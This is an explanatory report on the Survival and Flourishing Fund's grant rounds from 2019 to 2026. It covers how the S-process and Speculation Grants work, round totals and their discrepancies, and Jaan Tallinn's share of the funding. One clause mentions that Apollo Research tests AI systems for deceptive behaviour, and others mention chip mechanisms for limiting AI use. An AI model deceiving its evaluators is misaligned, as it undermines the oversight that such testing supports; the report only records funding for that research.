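# Survival and Flourishing Fund grant rounds, 2019 to 2026: amounts, donors and recipients

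## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and how a grant round works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised charitable grants since 2019, mostly for work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Usually once or twice a year, it collects applications, asks a small group of outside advisers to judge them, and publishes a list of recommended amounts, which one or more wealthy donors then pay. Its home page lists each grant's donor, organisation, amount and purpose, and the charity that receives the payment.

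SFF calls the donor a Funder, each adviser a Recommender, and a full cycle of applications, evaluation and recommendations a round. Rounds are named by year and sometimes by half or quarter, as in SFF-2019-Q4 or SFF-2023-H1. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", which is fairly accurate because SFF runs the application form and the evaluation, while the Funders keep their money until the end and decide for themselves whether to give it. "SFF gave a million dollars to X" is therefore shorthand for a Funder giving X the money after an SFF round recommended it.

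The donor is usually Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and is now one of the best-known funders of work on AI risk. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers. BERI's money had come from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. He had also co-founded BERI, and he co-developed the method SFF uses to divide the money.

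SFF is a virtual fund, but it keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity. Donors to this kind of fund give money to the host charity, then advise it on where to send the money. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the evaluation software and handles some payments, including grants to businesses.

### What the money is for

SFF's stated aim is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. In practice, most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors in the field. An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Possible examples include an engineered pandemic and an AI system that people can no longer control.

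AI safety research is technical work on how to make AI systems do what people intend, test whether they are dangerous, and find out what is going on inside them. AI policy work covers the laws, standards and treaties that govern AI, as well as lobbying and campaigning for them. Tallinn wants both kinds of work. On the policy side, the bulletin's summary of his priorities lists liability laws, speed limits, data-centre certification and off-switches. On the technical side, it lists safety specifications for AI and controls built into the hardware.

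Many grants also go to organisations from two overlapping communities. The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong in the late 2000s. Its members try to reason better under uncertainty, and they worried about advanced AI long before most people did. Effective altruism is a slightly younger movement whose followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some focus on global poverty or animal welfare, others on existential risk. The Center for Applied Rationality and the Centre for Effective Altruism, both on SFF's list for 2026, clearly belong to these communities, but classifying many other recipients is a matter of judgement.

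SFF is a mid-sized donor in this field. According to the bulletin's rough figures for 2025, SFF gave $35 million, while Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million for AI safety.

### One application, from form to payment

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for example, lists a recommendation of $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to AI safety work on research projects in teams.

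Applicants start with an online form, which is open all year, and the submission date determines which round the application enters. A charity can apply directly, as can a company that has incorporated and has a bank account. A project with no legal existence of its own, or a researcher working alone, needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the grant on their behalf. AI Safety Camp, for example, uses Ashgro, Inc. The form has a bad reputation among applicants. Chen, who runs a funding platform, calls it the most complicated he has ever come across. He was speaking in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Oliver Habryka, who helped build SFF's method.

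Filling in the form also requests a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that a single person (a "Speculator") can approve from a personal budget without waiting for the round. SFF guarantees consideration in a round only to applicants who have received one by two weeks after the deadline. A Recommender can still add an application without a Speculation Grant but rarely does, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Speculators therefore make the first selection, before any Recommender has to look at the form. AI Safety Camp received $20,000 at this stage.

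Tallinn or an SFF adviser chose each of the Speculators. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the scheme began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of about $4 million. One of them was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), who announced his $200,000 budget in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* and invited readers to apply for it. By February 2025, there were about 40 Speculators with about $20 million, all of it from Tallinn, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*.

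Speculators have a reason to be careful, because the next round's Recommenders evaluate their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with a budget of $200,000 grants $50,000 to an institute. The Recommenders later judge that grant to have done as much good as $33,000 spent on the best use of money in their round. Tallinn has decided to replenish budgets at three times the measured value, so the Speculator gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000 to give away. A poor grant shrinks the budget. The money never belongs to the Speculator, but the arrangement rewards guessing what future Recommenders will like.

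Speculation Grants exist to get money to organisations quickly, but SFF can halt them. Habryka says that in 2026 it stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations partway through the process, leaving about 25 of them waiting for money they had been told to expect. He is not a neutral source, as he has since announced a competing scheme, Lightcone Commons, which uses the same method with four rounds a year.

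SFF and the Funders then draw up a list of candidate Recommenders, and SFF invites a different mix each time. In 2025 there were twelve Recommenders, nine of whom let SFF publish their names. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, and they choose which ones to study in depth. Habryka finds even the skimming requirement absurd, because it makes people with no background in biodefence, for example, read biodefence proposals. Recommenders assign numerical values to the applications, argue about them in meetings, and can change their numbers until the last meeting ends.

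### The S-process

SFF calculates grant amounts with software that runs what it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". For each application, a Recommender enters how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls off. Together, these entries determine the order in which the Recommender would spend money. For example, the first $10,000 might go to one organisation, the next $10,000 to another, and then perhaps some more to the first. The Funder similarly enters how valuable it would be to entrust the next dollar to each Recommender. The software can then work out how any sum would be distributed before it is spent, so a Funder considering another million dollars can see exactly which grants it would fund.

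The money entrusted to each Recommender is allocated in small steps, without a vote. Each step goes to whatever that Recommender still values most, given what the other Recommenders' money has already funded. An organisation that one Recommender strongly favours and the rest ignore can therefore receive more than one that everybody mildly likes. SFF built the system to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and it warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. For example, AI Safety Camp's entire $200,000 came from the three Recommenders of one specialised panel, and the other nine contributed nothing.

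The 2025 round included a partial counterweight, an artificial participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everybody's values with equal weight. Roughly a tenth of the money recommended in that round went through it. For the rest, a large grant is good evidence that somebody on the panel believed strongly in the organisation, but much weaker evidence that the panel as a whole did.

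### The Funder's last word, and the payment

After the simulation, the Funder can still adjust the amounts, make grants that the process did not recommend, or withhold ones that it did. Habryka thinks the best thing about the design is that the Funder decides last. A rich person who sets up a foundation has to trust its staff before seeing what they will do, whereas an SFF Funder sees the proposed grants first and can still decline to fund them. Deciding last also gives the Funder a chance to catch Recommenders who game the process by ranking a good organisation low because they expect somebody else to pay for it.

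SFF has changed how its published results treat grants that a Recommender opposes. In the first half of 2021, when Tallinn shared the role of Funder with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, any Recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains that a Funder might still pay for such a grant, which would then be missing from the round's results. Published results can therefore leave out money that a Funder gave because of the round. By 2025, a Recommender who objected to a grant could have it marked with an asterisk.

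According to SFF, a round lasts six to eight months. Payment follows the announcement. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 consisted of $90,000 outright, of which the Speculation Grant had already supplied $20,000, and $110,000 that depended on the camp's own fundraising. The payee was Ashgro, and the grant was for general support, so the camp could spend it on any of its work. Most grants on the list are also for general support. The payee is sometimes a charity that receives the money for another group. In 2026, BERI was the receiving charity for the Oxford China Policy Lab and the ILINA Program, among others, so anyone adding up grants by payee would credit BERI with a large amount of money meant for other groups.

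### How else money reaches the list

Speculation Grants are mostly an advance on the main recommendation. If the round recommends more than the organisation has already received, the Funder pays the difference; if it recommends less, the organisation keeps what it has. The organisation's total is therefore the larger of the two amounts, not their sum. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, had received $433,911 in Speculation Grants before the 2025 round recommended $289,000 for it, so it kept the $433,911.

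The $110,000 that AI Safety Camp still had to earn was a matching pledge, a form of grant that SFF introduced in 2025. The Funder matches the outside donations a recipient raises, at a set rate and up to a limit. Applicants choose the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar, and those who ask for a pledge get extra weight in the S-process. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* states that SFF checks the recipient's donation records before the Funder pays, and that the pledge does not legally bind the Funder. The home page uses a double dagger to mark these sums, which are maximums that may never be paid in full.

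The Initiative Committee doesn't take applications. It looks for people and projects its members would like to support and approaches them. Its members are Tallinn, Critch, a second SFF adviser named Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters. SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* dates the committee to 2024. SFF's *Initiative Committee* page lists that year's grants, which include $4 million for Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, and $1 million for the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Recommenders don't evaluate these grants, so they reflect the preferences of Tallinn and a few people close to him more directly than grants from a round do.

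Some people have more than one role in the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was a Recommender in 2024 and 2025, is a Speculator, and received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from the Initiative Committee in 2024. Critch's own research at Berkeley received $898,000 from Tallinn in the first round of 2021. SFF has some rules for such overlaps. For example, when a Speculator also serves as a Recommender, the software removes that person's values before it scores their Speculation Grants. Because the field is small, a panel of people who know it well will probably always include some who have received money from it.

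### Tracks and theme rounds

Within a round, a track is a group of Recommenders with its own theme and budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three tracks, and SFF kept all three in 2025 and 2026. The Main track has no special theme. For 2026 it had six Recommenders and a planned budget of $10 million to $20 million. The Freedom track looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or anywhere else. The Fairness track looks for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power now. For 2026 these two tracks each had three Recommenders and a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million.

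Applicants can flag a proposal for the Freedom or Fairness track, but Recommenders in every track may fund any eligible application. In 2025 they funded proposals outside their own track's focus so often that SFF called its per-track figures less meaningful. The Freedom Recommenders, for example, funded an AI safety training camp.

In 2026 SFF added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which covers technologies for improving people's own bodies and minds. Each has its own supplementary form, its own Recommenders with experience of the subject, and an expected $2 million to $4 million in funding. SFF named Tallinn as the Funder for all three.

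## The total of each round

SFF's grant rounds have grown from under $1 million in the third quarter of 2019 to more than $60 million in the 2026 Main Round, which includes the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks but not the three theme rounds. The rate of growth in between is less certain because SFF's published figures give two different totals for most rounds.

The announced total is the figure SFF stated when it published a round's results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* has most of these, along with the estimate SFF made before each round. The listed total is the sum of a round's entries in the grant list on SFF's home page. SFF doesn't publish listed totals, so those in the table come from adding up the list as it stood on 16 November 2026. They count matching pledges in full, even though Funders may never have to pay them. Amounts are in millions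 of dollars.

| Round | SFF's estimate | Announced total | Listed total | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | – | – | 0.880 | 6 |
| 2019-Q4 | 1–2 | 2.01 | 0.920 | 14 |
| 2020-H1 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 | 1.820 | 28 |
| 2020-H2 | 2.5–3 | 3.625 | 3.605 | 29 |
| 2021-H1 | 9–10 | 9.756 | 9.756 | 34 |
| 2021-H2 | 8–12 | 9.609 | 9.609 | 19 |
| 2022-H1 | 5–10 | 8.063 | 8.723 | 32 |
| 2022-H2 | 8 | 10 | 9.499 | 28 |
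| 2023-H1 | 10 | 21 | 20.081 | 29 |
| 2023-H2 | 9–21 | 21.29 | 11.156 | 47 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 | 19.857 | 80 |
| 2024 hardware round | 1–4 | 4.1 | 4.099 | 9 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 | 34.335 | 88 |
| 2026 Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 | 63.135 | 115 |

SFF's announcements begin with 2019-Q4, so the round before it has no estimate or announced total. The hardware round funded work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, mechanisms in or around AI chips that could enforce limits on how people use the chips.

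### Why the totals differ

The two totals match, apart from rounding, in five of the thirteen rounds that have both. They differ in the other eight, for more than one reason.

The 2019-Q4 gap is the easiest to explain. That round had two Funders, Tallinn and SFF itself, which was still giving away money it had received from BERI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists 29 grants totalling $2.01 million: 14 from SFF, worth $920,000, and 15 from Tallinn, worth $1.09 million. The home page lists only SFF's 14, so it omits the six recipients that got money from Tallinn alone. One is the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation, which received $150,000 from him.

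SFF promised in the announcement to list the grants it made itself on its home page, and it probably never went back to add Tallinn's. From 2020 onwards the list includes other Funders' grants. The rounds shrank slightly between late 2019 and early 2020, from $2.01 million to $1.82 million, although the listed totals doubled.

In 2022-H1 the listed total is instead $660,000 higher than the announced one. Speculation Grants account for $135,000 of the difference. The amounts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) add up to $8.588 million, but five recipients had already received more in Speculation Grants than the round recommended for them. For example, the Foresight Institute, a charity that promotes emerging technologies, had received $80,000 and was recommended $15,000, and the Cave Exploration Society had received $20,000 and was recommended $5,000. The home page shows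 the larger amount for each of the five, which brings the listed total to $8.723 million.

That still leaves a gap of $525,000 between the recommendations and the announced total. SFF most likely calculated its total before it had finished adding grants. SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), for the following round, says that more grants may appear as SFF confirms their details. SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) says that some grants might also never happen if the Funders find them too difficult or time-consuming to finalise.

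SFF has also been inconsistent about which amount it lists when a Speculation Grant exceeds the recommendation. For 2022-H1 and 2024, the home page lists the Speculation Grant. For example, it lists $480,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University in 2024, although the 2024 announcement shows a recommendation of only $32,000. For 2023-H2 and 2025, the home page lists the recommendation, so the Center for AI Safety's 2025 entry is smaller than the Speculation Grant it kept.

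In 2025 these overpayments came to $590,000, the whole difference between the $34.92 million announced and the $34.33 million SFF recommended. The effect is small on the round's total but can be large for a single organisation. For example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute has an entry of $85,000 for 2025 but received $235,000 in Speculation Grants.

The same practice probably explains the $505,000 gap in 2026. The 2026 list includes grants of $4,000 and $5,000. These are oddly small, because nearly every application that reaches the Recommenders has a Speculation Grant, and no recipient in the 2024 or 2025 results had one below $10,000. Some of these organisations had probably already received Speculation Grants larger than the amounts listed. Such grants may also explain the gaps of $0.5 million in 2022-H2 and $0.9 million in 2023-H1, although SFF announced both of those totals as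 round numbers, so part of the difference could be loose rounding.

### Lightspeed Grants and the second half of 2023

For 2023-H2, SFF announced almost twice as much as its home page lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) breaks the $21.29 million into three parts:

- $9.16 million that SFF's own round recommended
- $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own Recommenders
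- $2.51 million that recipients had already been given above the recommended amounts

Tallinn was the largest Funder of both programmes, and he asked SFF to include Lightspeed's grants in its announcement. The programmes ran at the same time and attracted similar applicants. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF entered them into the S-process to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. SFF's $9.16 million therefore partly reflects Lightspeed's grants. Without them, some organisations would presumably have looked more in need of money, and SFF's Recommenders might have given them more.

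Lightspeed's grants ranged from $1,000 to almost $500,000, and many supported individual researchers. SFF's home page includes about $2 million from the second of Lightspeed's two tranches and nothing from the first, so some organisations' entries combine their SFF money with part of their Lightspeed money.

For example, the home page lists $643,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, whereas the announced total includes $882,500. Tallinn's grants to Apollo through SFF and its sister company came to $605,331, and Lightspeed recommended another $277,169. The home page omits the $239,500 of Lightspeed's recommendation that belonged to the first tranche and includes only the remaining $37,669. Across the round, the list omits about $7.6 million of Lightspeed's money in this way, and dozens of Lightspeed recipients have no entry.

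The $2.51 million in overpayments includes $777,000 of a $1 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before the round ended, Tallinn decided on his own to give the $1 million to physicist Max Tegmark's research group. The Recommenders' work then produced a recommendation of $223,000 for the same group. Tallinn's grant replaced that recommendation, and SFF counted the difference as an overpayment.

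The remaining $1.73 million came from Speculation Grants that exceeded the eventual recommendations. More than half of that went to two recipients. The SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers, had received $885,000 by the time SFF and Lightspeed together recommended about $346,000. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had received $577,000, against a recommendation of $60,000 from Tallinn's money. The round also recommended $769,000 for the Centre from its other Funder, the Future of Life Institute, so the Centre shows an excess only because SFF set the Speculation Grant against Tallinn's share alone.

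The total for 2023-H2 is $21.29 million if it counts the money that Tallinn and his co-Funder expected to give in association with the round, and $9.16 million if it counts what SFF's own process recommended. The second figure is at the very bottom of the estimated range. The listed $11.16 million matches neither total and is best avoided when comparing years.

### Estimates and outcomes

SFF gives applicants a rough estimate of a round's total before the round begins. For example, the *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) estimated about $8 million, and the round came to $10 million.

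That was typical. Of the thirteen rounds with both an estimate and an announced total, ten exceeded the top of the estimate and none fell below the bottom. Of those ten, 2019-Q4 was over by only $10,000, the hardware round by only $100,000, and 2023-H2 only because of Lightspeed. In the other seven, the total exceeded the top of the estimate by at least a fifth, and in 2023-H1 and 2026 it was more than double the top.

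In its recent estimates, SFF seems to have assumed that the previous round was unusually large. Since 2023, the top of each estimate has been about the same as the previous round's total or well below it. After announcing $34.92 million for 2025, SFF estimated $14 million to $28 million for the 2026 Main Round, so an applicant would have expected a smaller round than in 2025, but it was over 80% larger. SFF foresaw only one big jump, in 2021, when it estimated $9 million to $10 million after a $3.6 million round and the total was $9.756 million.

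This follows partly from how a round works. SFF has to make its estimate before the Recommenders have evaluated anything, and the Funder decides last. The estimate is closer to a cautious forecast of how much the Funder will want to give than to a budget, and a Funder who likes the applications can give more than the estimate.

The 2024 and 2025 results show where the extra money went. SFF had a separate estimate for each track:

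| Recommenders | 2024 estimate | 2024 recommended | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom track | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness track | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | 1.69 | – | 3.58 |

These amounts are also in millions of dollars and exclude Speculation Grants above the recommendations. The Main track accounted for most of the excess in 2024, and the Freedom track did in 2025. The Freedom track's three Recommenders directed nearly as much as the Main track's six, and three and a half times the most that SFF had expected. Tallinn evidently trusted them with much more money than SFF had planned.

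Applications flagged for the Freedom theme alone received $1.11 million from all the Recommenders combined, and those flagged for both Freedom and Fairness received $10.71 million, so the $13.99 million does not measure spending on the Freedom theme. More than half of the round's money, $18.91 million, went to applications flagged for neither theme.

SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 across the Main Round and the three theme rounds, but the Main Round alone reached $63.64 million. The published grants include a large contribution from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, although SFF had named only Tallinn as the Funder. The new donor can't fully explain the higher total, because Tallinn's share of the listed grants would have exceeded $28 million by itself.

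As of 21 November 2026, the theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement had no reported totals and no entries in SFF's grant list. SFF planned to announce all three by the end of that month and pay the grants by the end of March 2027. Together they will add $6 million to $12 million if each stays within its estimate, but given SFF's record, they may well add more.

### The cumulative total

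The listed totals of the fourteen rounds add up to $197.5 million. The home page also includes 28 grants that the Initiative Committee made in 2024, worth $16.6 million, which bring the listed total to about $214 million. About $151 million of this dates from 2025 or earlier, so the 2026 Main Round makes up nearly 30% of the total.

Using the announced total for every round that has one gives a fuller estimate of about $227 million. Most of the extra $13 million comes from 2023-H2. Both figures include grants that may fall through and matching pledges that recipients may fail to earn, so neither measures the money recipients have received. In 2025 alone, $9.71 million of the recommended money was conditional in this way.

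The choice of total also affects the trend. By listed totals, SFF's 2025 round ($34.3 million) was larger than the two 2023 rounds combined ($31.2 million). By announced totals, it was smaller ($34.9 million against $42.3 million). The order reverses only because the announced total for 2023 includes Lightspeed's $9.62 million. Without it, that total is $32.7 million.

Comparing 2024 with 2025 raises a similar problem. The two 2024 rounds came to $24 million on the list, so SFF's rounds grew by more than 40% the following year. But adding the Initiative Committee's grants raises the 2024 total to $40.6 million, so the 2025 total is lower. The home page has no committee grants for 2025 or 2026. Either the committee made none, which would be a real change in how Tallinn gives, or SFF hasn't listed them.

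By any of these counts, SFF's rounds totaled less than $6 million in 2020 and more than ten times as much in 2026.

### The number and size of grants

In the early rounds, SFF listed each Funder's contribution on a separate line, so one recipient could have several entries. LessWrong has three in 2020-H1: $290,000 from SFF, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from Jed McCaleb. That round's 28 entries cover only 14 recipients. Since 2023-H2, SFF has put jointly funded grants on one line, so the number of entries is much closer to the number of recipients. Occasional duplicates remain, such as the two 2026 entries for AISafety Info.

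Grants were small at first. In 2019-Q4, the two Funders together gave $2.01 million to 20 recipients. Half of them received $70,000 or less, and the largest amount, $300,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute.

By 2023-H1 a typical grant was several times larger. The round had 29 entries with a median of $380,000, and eight entries of at least $1 million made up almost two-thirds of the money. The biggest was $3.25 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities.

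In 2024 SFF listed a total of $19.9 million, close to the $20.1 million of 2023-H1, but divided it among 80 entries, nearly three times as many. The median fell to about $165,000, and only three grants reached $1 million. This is probably partly because SFF had twelve Recommenders in 2024, up from six in 2023-H2. With twice as many people choosing, more organisations are likely to find the one Recommender they need to back them, and each Recommender has a smaller share of the money to give.

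Grants have since become larger and more numerous. The median grant rose to about $240,000 in 2025 and $329,000 in 2026, while the number of entries rose to 88 and then 115. From 2025 to 2026, the number of entries grew by 31% and the average grant size by 41%, so larger grants contributed somewhat more to the 2026 increase than additional grants did.

The range of amounts within a round has also become very wide. In 2026, 18 entries of at least $1 million accounted for $31.3 million, half of the round. The largest was $3.68 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, including a matching pledge of $493,000. Another 18 entries, each less than $50,000, totalled $432,000.

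## Jaan Tallinn's contributions

Jaan Tallinn has paid or promised $160.9 million of the $197.5 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists for its fourteen rounds, a little over 80%. The Initiative Committee's grants, all from him, bring his listed total to $177.5 million. Both of his totals are sums of the grants listed on SFF's home page on 16 November 2026, and they count matching pledges in full.

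### His money in each round

Amounts are in millions of dollars. The 2019-Q4 row uses SFF's announcement, because the home page omits Tallinn's part of that round.

| Round | From Tallinn | From others | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | 0 | 0.880 | 0% |
| 2019-Q4 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 54% |
| 2020-H1 | 0.920 | 0.900 | 51% |
| 2020-H2 | 2.705 | 0.900 | 75% |
| 2021-H1 | 9.513 | 0.243 | 98% |
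| 2021-H2 | 8.859 | 0.750 | 92% |
| 2022-H1 | 8.723 | 0 | 100% |
| 2022-H2 | 9.499 | 0 | 100% |
| 2023-H1 | 20.081 | 0 | 100% |
| 2023-H2 | 9.608 | 1.548 | 86% |
| 2024 | 19.857 | 0 | 100% |
| 2024 hardware round | 2.699 | 1.400 | 66% |
| 2025 | 34.335 | 0 | 100% |
| 2026 Main Round | 34.104 | 29.031 | 54% |

The early rows understate Tallinn's contribution. In 2019 the "others" were SFF itself, which was distributing its starting grant of roughly $2 million from BERI. That grant came from Tallinn's donations, so nearly all of the $1.8 million SFF spent in the two 2019 rounds was originally his.

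SFF's donor-advised fund paid out another $1.08 million in 2020, bringing its total to $2.88 million, about $0.9 million more than BERI's starting grant. The source of the extra money is unknown. If it also came from Tallinn, his share of the two 2020 rounds would be 86% and 87% instead of 51% and 75%.

Since 2021, Tallinn has been the only donor in five of the ten rounds. In those five, each Recommender's influence depended on how much Tallinn trusted them.

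### Whether his giving has grown

Tallinn's listed contributions increased from $3.6 million in 2020 to $18.4 million in 2021 and stayed at about that level in 2022. They then rose to $29.7 million in 2023 and $39.2 million in 2024, counting the Initiative Committee. They were $34.3 million in 2025 and are $34.1 million so far in 2026.

Tallinn's contributions fell by $231,000 between the 2025 round and the 2026 Main Round, while the listed total rose by $28.8 million. The new money came from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn is a donor on all 115 entries for 2026, but his average contribution fell from $390,000 in 2025 to $297,000.

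Tallinn is also due to fund the three theme rounds. If these rounds stay within their estimates, his total for 2026 will be between $40 million and $46 million, the highest of any year on the list.

Tallinn's 2023 total is probably too low. SFF's list leaves out about $10 million in Lightspeed grants and overpayments from that year. If all of that money was his, he gave nearly $40 million in and around the 2023 rounds. His contributions would then have been roughly level from 2023 to 2025, even though the listed figures rise and then fall.

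### The Initiative Committee's grants

The 2024 peak depends on the Initiative Committee, whose 28 grants come to $16.6 million. Its median grant was $400,000, against about $165,000 in that year's main round, and five grants of at least $1 million made up just over half of the money. These are the largest recipients, with what Tallinn gave the same organisations through the 2024 rounds, in millions of dollars:

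| Recipient | Through the committee | Through the 2024 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mila | 4.00 | – |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1.92 | 0.51 |
| HitRecord | 1.20 | – |
| Signal Foundation | 1.00 | – |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1.00 | – |
| Longview Philanthropy | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Epoch AI | 0.60 | – |
| Safe AI Forum | 0.50 | 0.58 |
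| Saturn Data | 0.50 | – |

Mila received $4 million for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, more than any single entry in SFF's rounds. Lightcone received $1.72 million for general support and $200,000 for hardware prototypes. The general support grant alone was more than three times what the 2024 Recommenders gave Lightcone. If the committee's money came first, the Recommenders may have thought Lightcone needed less from them, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean Tallinn valued Lightcone more than they did.

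Some of the grants look like the committee's own ideas. For example, it gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls technology exports. It also gave $900,000 for prototypes of flexHEGs, the chip mechanisms that the hardware round funded. Tallinn gave $2.7 million in that round, which brought his 2024 spending on flexHEGs to $3.6 million. The $900,000 includes two identical $100,000 grants to Jacob Lagerros, which could be separate payments or one payment that SFF listed twice.

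Other recipients are less typical of SFF grantees. HitRecord, an online media company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, received $1.2 million for its AI safety project. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, received $300,000, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford received $400,000. The smallest grant was a $16,000 scholarship top-up for Haydn Belfield, who studies the international governance of dangerous technologies.

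Outsiders have little chance of prompting such a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides an email address for the committee, but the address contains the word "unresponsive" and the fund doesn't promise that anyone will read the messages.

The committee's grants after 2024 are unknown, because SFF warns that its list may not include recent grants. Tallinn (2025) mentioned in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had made more than $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025. Some of that may have gone through the committee, but some was probably Speculation Grants. If the committee had kept up its 2024 pace, his listed grants for 2025 would have totaled about $51 million instead of $34 million, so it is unclear whether his giving fell after 2024.

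### His priorities

Tallinn has put existential risk first for as long as he has been funding SFF's rounds. A reader asked him why the Longevity Research Institute, the largest recipient in 2019-Q4, no longer appeared in the results. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2021) replied that he had always considered extending human lives less important than extending the life of civilisation. He was still happy to fund both, partly because they didn't compete much for talented people. He believed the institute was absent simply because it hadn't applied again.

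Tallinn has also funded work on AI's more immediate problems. According to Fortune (2020), he gave 350 units of the cryptocurrency ether to Faculty AI, a London company he had previously invested in, for a programme on algorithmic bias, transparency and data privacy.

By 2024 Tallinn was more insistent about acting quickly. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2024), he told a commenter that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race", meaning the race to build ever more powerful AI. He wrote that if that worked, there would be time for more deliberate projects.

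His published priorities have included ways of slowing AI down, such as the speed limits and off-switches mentioned earlier, as well as labelling requirements and a committee with the power to veto dangerous AI projects. In an online discussion with Tallinn, a critic argued that these measures would put little pressure on AI companies, because supposedly independent boards had repeatedly failed to restrain them and elaborate technical rules would be easy to get around. The critic suggested that campaigns with local residents against new data centres might do more.

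Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and he forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one. The priorities are guidance, and Recommenders are free to fund work outside them.

He is also open about not knowing which grants help. He wrote that "sign uncertainty", doubt about whether a project does more good than harm, is a recurring topic in debates during SFF rounds. In 2024 he called it surprisingly rare to find a project he was confident would do more good than harm. Asked in 2025 whether he had a plan for spending his fortune before advanced AI arrived, Tallinn said he had none, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to buy with it.

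Another reader asked why an Estonian gives so much in the United States. Tallinn replied that there were better options there, and that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford. He also co-founded two of the recipients, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. SFF's list for 2019 to 2021 shows about $640,000 for the institute and $290,000 for the centre and its collaborations with BERI, counting all donors.

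The 2026 theme rounds most clearly broaden what Tallinn funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says the rounds are meant to expand its causes and reach organisations that earlier rounds might have missed. Tallinn had funded a few climate and animal projects before, but no earlier round had reserved money for them. If the theme rounds stay within their estimates, they will account for roughly 15% to 26% of his SFF funding for the year.

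### The ether pledge

Tallinn also gives outside SFF, and for several years he published how much. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he committed to a minimum amount of giving for 2020 to 2024. From 2021, the minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of one ether. In 2023, for example, the lowest price was $1,190.03, which made his minimum $23.8 million.

Using the lowest price gave him some protection against a crash, since one very bad day would reduce the minimum for the whole year. It also meant he couldn't know the exact amount until the year ended.

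He measured his giving in "endpoint grants", money that reaches an organisation doing the work instead of one that passes it on. For four of the five years, the amounts compare with SFF's list as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Pledged minimum | Giving he reported | His money on SFF's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 2021 | 14.4 | 22 | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 23.8 | 44 | 29.7 |
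| 2024 | 42 | 51 | 39.2 |

Tallinn gave more than the minimum each time, but exceeded it by much less in 2024 than in 2023. Between those years, the minimum rose by 76% and his reported giving by only 16%. The price of ether determined the minimum, but it doesn't explain how much more he gave.

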